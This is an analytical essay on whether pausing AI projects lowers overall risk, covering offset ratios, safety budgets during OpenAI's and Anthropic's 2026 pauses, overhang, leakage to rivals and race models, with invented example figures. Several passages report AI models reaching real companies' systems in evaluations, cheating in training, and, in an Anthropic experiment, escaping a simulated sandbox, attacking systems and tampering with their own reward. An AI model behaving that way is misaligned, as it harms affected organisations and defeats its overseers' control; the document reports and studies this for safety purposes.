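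One of Bostrom's examples was nanotechnology, where tiny machines that copy themselves and destroy their surroundings might be much easier to build than a defence against them. It would then be better to develop the defence first, even if both were going to arrive eventually. His *Superintelligence* later restated the principle in terms of the relative speed at which different technologies develop. When an AI project is halted, we should therefore ask which technologies the freed resources speed up, as well as by how much.

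Later writers have applied the idea to AI and its chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that policymakers could allocate compute to technologies that reduce risks, but acknowledges that many AI systems have both good and harmful uses. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international body that would restrict today's training methods and look for safer designs. It concedes that there is little evidence so far for such designs and warns that the search could itself be dangerous if poorly managed.

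A project's stated purpose doesn't show whether it will raise or lower risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to build defences. Kahn calls this reasoning circular, since the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

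The case for narrow systems during a pause is based on how unevenly AI models improve. They get better mainly at what developers train them to do, and good data and practice tasks for each field cost money. Developers currently spend heavily on coding, long tasks and the automation of AI research, which also seem to be the skills most likely to lead to a loss of control. Pausing work on those skills alone would free chips, money and people for fields such as biology and materials science.

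This could work even under a cap on total compute. If a developer spent a frontier model's whole budget of compute and data on biology, the resulting model might be far better at biology than a general model of the same size, optimistically by a factor of 10 to 100. Developers would also keep a profitable business, so they would have less reason to break the pause. In the long run, science would probably advance more slowly than with unrestricted AI development, because the general models that help in every field would stop improving.

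All of this assumes that skills learned in one field carry over only weakly to others. If they carry over strongly, a biology model might learn general research skills and become dangerous in the way the pause was meant to prevent. Specialising would also help less, since a general model could apply what it learned in other fields to biology. Narrow systems' safety and their advantage over general ones therefore both depend on skills carrying over weakly, so if one is lost, the other likely will be too.

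Even if the assumption holds, work on narrow systems can advance general capability. A developer could claim that machine learning research tasks make its biology model better, include them in the training, and end up with a model that can improve AI systems. To catch this, an inspector would have to keep checking the data and tasks in every large run, which is harder than checking how many chips a company uses. Engineers could also later apply a training method developed for proteins to a general model.

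Narrow systems differ in how much harm people can do with them. Stanford researchers have already used AI to create a synthetic virus, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A biology model might be very unlikely to escape human control and still help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. Moving chips from a general coding model to a biology model could therefore have an offset ratio close to zero if we count only loss of control, but above one if we also count engineered pandemics. A system that only proves theorems would be much harder to misuse in this way, so the choice of field may matter as much as the decision to specialise.

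## Can a halt also cut the safety budget?

A halt can free resources for safety research, but it can also reduce the safety work a developer was already doing. If the project's budget funded its safety team, cancelling the project may end that funding. Researchers may lose access to the model they were studying or to the systems they ran it on. A halt that costs the company revenue also leaves less money for safety later. Each of these losses adds risk elsewhere, which raises the offset ratio.

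### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The clearest example of a safety team not getting its promised resources didn't involve a halt. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that amount. The team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more chips. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, puts the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

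Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not comment. But the sources' account fits a public complaint by Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Leike said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

The wording made the promise hard to check. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and it gave no timetable. One source told Kahn that this could mean 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep its promise, and the promised amount has become a smaller share of its compute as the company has grown. If OpenAI's compute were now ten times what it was in 2023, the promised 20 percent would be 2 percent of the current total.

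Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to get compute for it. A safety budget that depends on one person or one project is easy to lose when a company reorganises after a halt. A developer that promises to protect safety spending during a halt should therefore say how much it will spend and by when.

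### Safety under the research division

OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the arrangement seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt it would give safety enough priority.

In March 2026, on the day he told staff about Sora's closure, Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres, according to The Information. Heath reported that safety moved to the research organisation under Mark Chen, and security to the scaling organisation under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

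*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company put safety and research under a single new vice-president. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from new models, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

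David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and published an essay in which he called the company's culture broken. Later that month, Aleksander Madry, a former head of Preparedness, agreed to return and work on safety with Pachocki, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

The halts probably did not cause the reorganisation, because the March changes accompanied a commercial closure and the July merger came before OpenAI's safety halts. The new structure affects who allocates resources when they are scarce, though. Safety researchers who work close to the capability teams may see new models earlier, and they may keep their positions when a project ends. But they also answer to an executive responsible for the pace of research. In August, OpenAI gave safety jobs priority in its secure environments, so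 the arrangement does not seem to have hurt safety on that occasion.

### Safety work that the pauses interrupted

In July, OpenAI halted tool use by frontier models in its research clusters, which stopped safety experiments as well as capability work. OpenAI restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly", but many Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August. The company has not disclosed how many of them were safety jobs or how long those waited. The loss to safety work may have been considerable, because safety and security tests had been using most of the compute for Astra experiments.

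The September pause, which also covered evaluations, lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, and the exercise also uncovered one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore interrupted some safety work but made room for more security testing.

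Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and internal evaluations only briefly. The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* puts the outside suspension at about a month. These evaluations simulate real hacking problems to find out what a model can do, and Anthropic calls them a critical step. Its models had also reached real companies' systems during these evaluations, so the suspension stopped both safety work and dangerous activity. A month without outside tests matters little if nobody uses the untested model, but it matters more if staff are already using it or the company keeps to its release date.

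People also moved into safety work that same year, though not always for long. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a security effort that began in April. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

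Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety during its August pause. After the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it would concentrate on making future models safer (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries*, 2026). In its August statement, OpenAI promised to invest "aggressively" in alignment research but gave no figure. On balance, the halts of 2026 seem to have increased the number of people working on safety while interrupting some of their experiments.

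### When a halt costs money

Lost income takes longer to affect safety work. Disney abandoned a $1 billion investment when OpenAI closed Sora. If a developer spent 5 percent of its money on safety and 50 percent on capability work, matching the shares of compute in Gan's reference case, losing $1 billion would shrink both budgets by the same proportion, cutting safety spending by $50 million and capability spending by $500 million.

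The greater danger is that managers cut the safety budget by more than its share. They might do so because customers don't pay directly for most safety research, and a company short of money wants its next product sooner. Managers have less reason to make such cuts at a developer with as much cash as Anthropic.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

How much an interruption matters depends partly on whether researchers can do the same work with older models. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, Altman and Brockman argued for putting more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about how to make future models safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", in which researchers find a problem in a real model, try a remedy and retest the model. If a halt takes the model away, researchers can't keep testing and fixing it.

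Some opponents of pauses make a similar argument from history. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose language model to experiment on, and critics say much of their theory was of little use for later systems. But a pause today would leave researchers with far better models than they had then.

Recent evidence strengthens the argument. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks did not reveal how severe the misalignment behind its cybersecurity incidents was. It also finds that more advanced models are harder to monitor and to stop from cheating in training. If some problems appear only in stronger models, researchers confined to weaker ones will find them late.

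Leike and Sutskever's team worked on a different premise, that existing models could help researchers prepare for later ones. In December 2023, it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for people who would one day have to supervise a system smarter than themselves. The team didn't need to build such a system to run the experiments, but a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

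In a newer example, from Anthropic's August post, researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 real practice environments in which a model could score well by cheating. They then put it in simulations of the summer's incidents, where another model generated the results of every action. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, and it would also tamper with its own reward. In the same cybersecurity simulations, neither the model before this training nor any of the several publicly available models tested behaved as badly.

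This experiment supports the reply that researchers can study dangerous behaviour without waiting for a stronger model to show it. They could create the behaviour deliberately in a model they already had. But they still needed a capable model and permission to train it, and a halt on all reinforcement learning would have stopped the experiment too.

The effect on safety research therefore depends mostly on whether researchers can keep using existing models, including unreleased ones. A company can stop training a stronger model and still let safety researchers run the strongest one it has. The outside evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November 2026 need this kind of access. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI will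 provide unreleased models, saved copies from different stages of training, and compute. Apollo could continue much of this work during a pause in training, but not if OpenAI deleted the copies or stopped running them.

The case for using the newest models is also stronger for a pause than for a cancellation. If a developer never builds or uses a model, nobody has to check it. But if the developer plans to resume, problems that researchers could have found during the pause may appear later, when there is less time to fix them.

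### Comparing safety work with dangerous activity

A halt can succeed even if the safety budget shrinks, because there may be less to protect against. It helps to compare both the budget and the amount of safety work per unit of dangerous activity before and after the halt. A unit might be an hour of tool use by a frontier model, with more dangerous models weighted more heavily.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each month a developer carries out 100 units of dangerous activity and 10 units of safety work. Each unit of safety work checks five units of activity. A checked unit of activity adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, and an unchecked one adds 0.04. The developer then halts a project in one of three situations.

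| All figures invented | Before the halt | Large project, few safety staff lost | Small project, most safety staff lost | Safety staff added, chips moved to riskier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activity | 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| Safety work | 10 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Safety work per 100 units of activity | 10 | 13.3 | 2.2 | 9.2 |
| Unchecked activity | 50 | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| Total risk (percentage points) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

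Halting the large project cuts the safety budget by a fifth, but total risk falls by more than half. Halting the small one raises total risk because most of the people who checked the company's other projects worked there. This halt removes 0.25 points of risk, but the lost checks add 1.05, so the offset ratio is 4.2. In the last column, the safety budget grows by a fifth, but total risk still rises because dangerous activity grows faster.

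Safety work per unit of activity doesn't by itself determine whether a halt reduces total risk. If halting the large project had ended all of the developer's safety work, this measure would have dropped to zero, but total risk would still have fallen slightly, to 2.4 points, because dangerous activity would have decreased by 40 percent.

The comparison also works better for some kinds of safety work than for others. The cost of monitoring scales with the amount of inference monitored, so if a halt cuts that inference in half, the monitoring budget can fall by half with no loss of protection. But if a halt cuts safety research in half, later models may lose the benefit of half the discoveries, however few models the company is training at the time.

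To apply the comparison to OpenAI's restrictions in August, we would need to know how much safety work on Astra stopped. OpenAI gave safety experiments priority, so they may have fallen by a smaller proportion than Astra's total compute. If so, safety research made up a larger share of the remaining work on Astra than before. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

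## Does the benefit survive when the halted work resumes?

A developer that pauses a project usually resumes it with more compute, because it keeps installing chips during the pause. Its other researchers also keep finding better training methods. The resumed project may therefore move faster than before and make up some of the lost time. Researchers call this stored-up capacity an overhang.

The developer would have bought the chips anyway. Because of the pause, its models are less advanced when the chips arrive, so each later step gets more compute than it would have had otherwise.

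The pauses of 2026 were too short to build much overhang. In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months, so it grows by about 17 percent in six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's latest delay. Under the square-root assumption, this extra compute would make research about 8 percent faster. After a one-year pause, compute would have quadrupled and research would go twice as fast.

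### The fear of a sudden jump

Some opponents of pauses think overhang could make a pause worse than no pause. They have in mind a government ban on training stronger models, which would probably not cover chip research because graphics processors have many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year ban and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the government then lifted the ban all at once, developers could immediately train far stronger models.

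Lifting the ban gradually would help, but the hardware that developers could legally use for training would still improve faster than it would have without a ban. The critics also doubt that politicians would manage a careful phase-out.

The critics fear a sudden jump in capability because developers rely on testing and correcting models to make them safe. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can also use the older, well-tested model to help check the new one. A sudden jump leaves less time for corrections, and the older models may be too weak to help. The critics conclude that the danger after a pause could outweigh the safety progress made during it.

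### Would progress catch up?

*Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the cap ends suddenly or developers find a way around it. Progress must also be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the cap.

A company's own pause can easily meet the first condition, because the company decides when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after disclosing the pause.

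The second condition is harder to judge. After a year's pause, a developer might catch up to where it would have been without the pause, or it might resume at its old rate and stay a year behind. AI Impacts expects something in between. It suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been nearly as strong, progress depends mostly on compute, and a developer with enough chips can catch up quickly. If it would have been much weaker, the developer also needs methods and experience that take time to build.

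The developer would probably recover only part of the progress lost during the halt. A very large training run goes better if the developer has already tried one a tenth of the size. Better models also speed up research, bring in revenue, and attract investors and talented staff, so a developer without them falls behind in ways that extra chips can't fix.

These reasons matter less when a company pauses only its largest runs, because it keeps earning revenue from customers and gaining experience from experiments, as OpenAI did in August. The company may therefore recover almost completely from a partial pause. It also has less lost progress to recover, because much of its research never stopped.

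AI Impacts doubts that developers barred from larger runs would improve their methods any faster. Staff who work on scaling up can't easily switch to inventing new methods, and a company that could have found better methods sooner would probably have done so already. Some improvements also work only at large scale. OpenAI's shift of compute from Astra to other models in August is weak evidence against AI Impacts' view. But overhang can build even if methods improve no faster than usual, as long as they keep improving while the large run is on hold.

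### The search for overhang in other technologies

If overhang were common, it should have appeared after interruptions to other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a burst of growth back to the old trend. It found no good examples.

The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once somebody put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Few people had spent much money on the record, so a more important technology might have benefited from a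 comparable advance sooner.

Optical cables show the expected pattern more clearly, but they are a poor test of a halt because no outside event interrupted progress. It slowed because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once.

Readers of the search proposed another example, navies between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the building of battleships, while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty lapsed in 1936 and war broke out, the US carrier fleet grew about eightfold by one reader's count. The search's author looked at tonnage data and at first saw something like overhang in the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of the other great powers. The data turned out to contain errors of up to a factor of ten. Another participant pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with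 or without the treaty. The war therefore seems to explain the growth better than overhang does.

AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced it a year later. Bans also drive away investors and students, who may not come back. And if the banned technology was a major source of demand for an input, as AI is for advanced chips, that input will probably improve more slowly during the ban.

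None of these explanations fits a company's own short pause very well. The company can lift it completely within weeks, and investors and chip makers have little reason to lose interest in the meantime. The historical search is therefore more reassuring about long government bans than about the pauses of 2026.

It is also limited evidence about AI. One reader told AI Impacts that many technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper. Long pauses in important technologies are also so rare that a search would probably find few examples of overhang even if overhang usually followed a pause.

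### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Gan shows that a pause can lower total risk even if the developer does catch up and safety research achieves nothing during the pause.

The scenario covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Research capacity is proportional to e^(γt), where t is time in months and γ is the growth rate of compute multiplied by the exponent relating research speed to compute. Compute doubles every six months and the exponent is one half, so research capacity doubles every twelve months.

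Each level of capability, F, requires a fixed amount of accumulated research. By month t, a developer that never pauses has accumulated an amount proportional to e^(γt) − 1. If it instead stops at month z for δ months, it misses an amount proportional to

C = e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz)

It has to make up this amount before it can reach any later level. Let t₀(F) be the month in which it would have reached level F at full speed, and t_p(F) the month in which it gets there after the pause. Then

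e^(γt_p(F)) = e^(γt₀(F)) + C

Differentiating this gives the time the developer spends at each later level, which is the full-speed time multiplied by e^(γt₀) / (e^(γt₀) + C). This factor is always less than one.

For a 12-month pause at the start, C is 2 − 1 = 1. After the pause, the developer passes through the first levels in half the usual time and the last ones in about 74 percent of the usual time. It reaches the final level 11.2 months after resuming, instead of the usual 18, so the pause delays that level by only 5.2 months.

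The developer passes through the same levels with or without the pause, so the step risk is the same. Only the state risk changes. If the developer pauses at level F*, the change in cumulative hazard is

ΔH = δh(F*) − ∫ h(F) t₀′(F) · C / (e^(γt₀(F)) + C) dF

where the integral runs from F* to 1. The first term is the exposure while waiting: the length of the pause multiplied by the monthly hazard of the model already in use. The integral is the exposure saved afterwards. It takes the state risk of each later level at full speed and multiplies it by the fraction of time saved there.

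If the pause comes at the start, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and the faster climb subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent. A six-week pause at the start would lower it by about half a percentage point.

The result depends heavily on when the pause begins. In the table, the figures for month 0 and the break-even date come from Gan, and the others are calculated with the same formula and settings.

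| Month in which a 12-month pause begins | Exposure while waiting | Exposure saved afterwards | Change in probability of catastrophe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | −4.7 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | −4.9 |
| 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.05 | 0.22 | +14 |

The amount by which a pause reduces risk depends little on when it starts, but the risk added by waiting rises steeply with a later start because the developer is holding a more dangerous model. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises total risk.

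An early pause works by replacing time at dangerous levels with time at a safe one. The world spends an extra year with the weakest model and almost seven months less in total with the stronger ones. If every model were equally dangerous, the pause would raise risk because the whole period would last 5.2 months longer.

A permanent cap on research does the opposite. If a rule holds capability work to 7.7 percent of compute instead of 50 percent, the final level arrives in month 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer moves more slowly through every level, including the most dangerous ones. A rule that makes researchers use models from 21 months earlier adds 16.8 points, because it slows progress most near the end.

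These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, but the direction of each effect is the same in a slower version. If the period takes 36 months at full speed, the early pause lowers the probability by 2.3 points and the cap raises it by 1.7.

### Does the speed of the catch-up matter?

In Gan's calculation, the benefit comes entirely from rapid progress after the pause, which the critics see as the danger. If compute didn't grow during the pause, the developer would resume at its old speed, and the pause would only add 0.028 to the cumulative hazard.

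The disagreement is about step risk. Gan assumes that the step hazard per month is proportional to speed. A developer that moves twice as fast faces twice the step hazard for half as long, so the total step risk is the same. The critics' argument about testing and correction implies that fast steps are more dangerous than slow ones. If the critics are right, the hazard per month rises more than proportionally with speed, and catching up adds step risk.

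The early pause would lose its whole benefit if the faster climb raised step risk by a quarter, because step risk contributes about 0.69 to the cumulative hazard in the scenario and the pause lowers the total by only 0.173. If the monthly step hazard rose with the square of speed, and the full-speed path remained as risky as before, the same pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points.

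Nobody has measured how step risk varies with speed, but a developer can partly control that risk. It could use the extra chips to repeat tests at each level instead of moving on sooner. That would reduce the step risk but give up some of the time savings that made the pause worthwhile.

### When is faster progress safer?

The same question arises for technology as a whole. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines whether faster progress makes human extinction, or an equally permanent disaster, more or less likely in the long run.

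They begin with state risk alone. If A is the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard at that level and Ȧ the speed of progress, then cumulative risk is

∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

This has the same form as the state term in Gan's model, except that it covers all technology and has no end date. Faster progress means less time at each level, so a temporary acceleration lowers the integral if it is finite. If the integral is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain with or without the acceleration. Permanently stopping all progress would not prevent catastrophe, because the hazard of today's technology would continue forever.

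Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the hazard to fall eventually. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. The hazard may then rise at first and fall later, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

This argument applies only when every technology speeds up together, as they acknowledge. In their counterexample, the hazard is the product of a dangerous technology and a safety factor that falls over time regardless of how the technology grows. If the safety factor at time t is 1/(1 + t)² and the technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If the technology grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

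Pausing one AI project differs from slowing all technology because other companies' security engineers, government inspectors and safety researchers can keep working during the pause. If their work makes the later project safer, a delay can reduce risk even though the world spends longer with the current models.

Step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, is the risk that comes with each dangerous experiment. If that risk is fixed, as in Russian roulette, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never doing the later ones lowers it.

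In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds the qualification that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate is then limited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

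Pausing and then rushing can be riskier than moving steadily at the same average speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the step hazard rises with the square of speed. A developer that moves at speed 1 for two years accumulates two units of step risk. If it stops for the first year and moves at speed 2 for the second, it covers the same distance but accumulates four units.

### When should a pause begin?

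Most real pauses teach researchers something. In Gan's model, the value of one more month of pause is then approximately

mA − w

where m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the model in use. This version leaves out the catch-up effect by assuming that the developer resumes at the pace it would have had without the pause.

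At the start of the scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a month of pause removes about 0.117 from the cumulative hazard. Pausing for a month later on removes less, because less danger remains ahead and the current model is more dangerous to hold, and from month 15.9 a pause adds to the hazard. This change comes at month 16.7 if the developer moves its capability compute to safety research during the pause, and at month 14.8 if all the compute goes to customers.

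There is also a case for pausing later, since stronger models may make safety research more productive. Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing lists overhang among the ways a pause can backfire, and in its multi-phase model a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. AI Impacts likewise thinks time is more valuable for safety when very dangerous models are close.

Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which capability compute moves to safety research. If research stays equally productive and its findings keep their value, it's best to begin the pause immediately, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Tripling the productivity of research by the end of the period doesn't change the best start date. But if half of what researchers learn also becomes useless over the period, it's better to wait until month 9.2. The pause then lowers the probability by 47.9 percentage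 points, compared with 44.8 if it begins immediately.

Waiting for the ideal moment therefore gains about three points in the most favourable case, and it requires the developer to know roughly where it is on the path. In the scenario, capability rises slowly for a year, and then half of the total gain and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months. A developer that expected a few more months of slow progress could easily pause too late.

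## Do other developers take up what one gives up?

When a developer pauses a project, its competitors keep working, and the pause may lead them to do more than they had planned. This extra work, called leakage, can occur because they gain the paused developer's chips, staff, customers or investors, or because the developer loses part of its lead (the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped).

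### "If we don't build it, then they will"

The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual explanation for why companies keep building AI that might be dangerous, which is that if they don't build it, others will. If this replaceability argument is right, halting a project achieves nothing, because somebody else does the same work.

A rival offsets a halt only if it does risky work that it would not otherwise have done. Suppose two companies are each about to take a step that carries 2 percentage points of risk. If one halts and the other continues as planned, total risk falls from about 4 points to 2. There is no leakage, because the second company would have taken its step anyway.

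The argument is stronger if only the first company to take the step creates the danger, perhaps because the first superintelligence would determine what happens to everyone. A rival's step then replaces the halted one, but it cancels the halt's full benefit only if it is just as dangerous. If rivals replace a share f of the halted work, and their work is d times as dangerous, leakage adds f × d to the offset ratio. Rivals that replace 80 percent of the work at three quarters of the danger add 0.6, so the halt keeps 40 percent of its benefit.

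Delay can also make the replacement safer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that each month of safety research multiplies the remaining hazard by e^(−0.086). On that assumption, a step is about 40% less dangerous if a rival takes it six months later and can use the safety research done by then. But the world also spends six more months with the current models, which adds some state risk.

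In the invented example, the halt removed 2.0 points of risk and the company's own use of the freed chips added back a net 0.35, so rivals would have to add another 1.65 points for the replaceability argument to hold.

### Chips and data centres

A developer that pauses for a few weeks normally keeps its chips, since it has to pay for most of them anyway. Competitors then get no extra compute. They are more likely to gain compute when a developer gives up a contract or stops ordering chips, because another company can take its place in the queue.

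The best-known example from 2026 is OpenAI's plan for a data centre in Norway. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reports that OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would use about half of the 230-megawatt site near Narvik. It never reached an agreement with Nscale, the company that runs the site. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April 2026 to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips there, adding to an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion. According to Quartz (2026), Nscale had earmarked this capacity for OpenAI.

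Microsoft took over the contract, but this may not be full replacement, because OpenAI may still use some of the chips. According to Techzine, OpenAI's spokesperson said it would now lease the capacity through Microsoft, which was cheaper. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* likewise quotes OpenAI as planning to "work with them to access compute in Norway". The chips also weren't running yet, since Nscale planned to deliver them in 2027, according to ArcticToday's *Nscale announces expanded deal with Microsoft in Norway* (2026).

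OpenAI had paused a similar plan in Britain a week earlier. Neither project was halted for safety reasons, but Narvik shows how quickly another company will take capacity when chips are scarce. Colossus 1, which Musk's company leased to Anthropic, is a clearer case of one developer's chips going to another.

Chip scarcity limits leakage as long as the halted developer keeps its chips, because rivals can't easily buy more. If it gives them up, others will probably use all of them. The risk then depends on the new user. A company that runs existing models for office workers adds less risk than one that trains a stronger model, and a developer with better safeguards may add less than the one that stopped.

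### Staff, customers and investors

Researchers who want to build the most capable models might leave a company that has stopped building them. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) feared that if only some countries imposed a pause, many researchers would move elsewhere to continue the work. He also feared that a badly enforced pause would drive the people most worried about risk out of AI development and leave it to those who worry less. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

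Few people would change employers over a six-week delay, especially if their company gives them other work, as Anthropic did when it moved staff to security and alignment. A researcher who does leave needs chips at the new company, and if its supply is fixed, those chips must come from colleagues. Some staff also favour slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites a statement on pacing AI development from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. These employees may be more likely to leave a company that refuses to pause than one that pauses.

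Customers can switch developers faster than researchers can, but a halt doesn't always give them a reason to. If a developer delays a model that nobody outside has used, its customers can still use its older models. They are more likely to leave if the developer withdraws a product, as OpenAI did with Sora, or if a competitor releases something much better during the delay.

A competitor without spare chips can't serve many new customers unless it takes compute from research. Gaining customers could therefore slow its capability work at first, and speed it up later when the extra revenue pays for more chips.

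Investors' money matters most to developers that are short of it. A company with as much cash as Anthropic wouldn't move much faster with another billion dollars if it couldn't buy more chips, but a smaller developer might use the money to pay for its first large training run. However, money that leaves one AI company doesn't have to go to another. Disney could have spent the billion dollars it withheld from OpenAI on films. A halt might also make investors more cautious about the whole industry if it convinces them that the danger is real.

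### How a smaller lead affects safety

A developer that pauses gives its rivals a chance to catch up. If the race is close when that developer resumes, every developer has more reason to skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives a simple model of this pressure.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

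Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ / (en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), as long as μ is below en.

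If all capabilities are public, the best team only has to be reckless enough to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level is Δ/e, capped at 1, where Δ is the gap between the two teams' capabilities. When μ is no greater than e, the average probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). The table applies both formulas with μ and e set to 1.

| Number of teams | Disaster if capabilities are unknown | Disaster if capabilities are public |
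|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in both columns, but when capabilities are public, the effect of removing one depends on which team withdraws. In the three-team case, the gap between neighbouring teams averages a quarter. If the leader withdraws, the second team takes the lead with the same average gap over the third, so the risk stays at 75 percent. The risk also stays the same if the third team withdraws, because the leader's gap over the second is unchanged. If the second team withdraws, the leader's average gap doubles and the risk falls to 50 percent.

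A leader's withdrawal from a three-team race is therefore a case of full replacement. If there were only two teams, the leader's withdrawal would leave the other team with no rival, and the model would predict complete safety.

A pause differs from a withdrawal because the leader returns with a smaller lead, Δ. If Δ falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader reduces its safety level by the same amount, and the probability of disaster rises from 60 to 70 percent. The model leaves out anything researchers learn during the pause, which could offset the increase.

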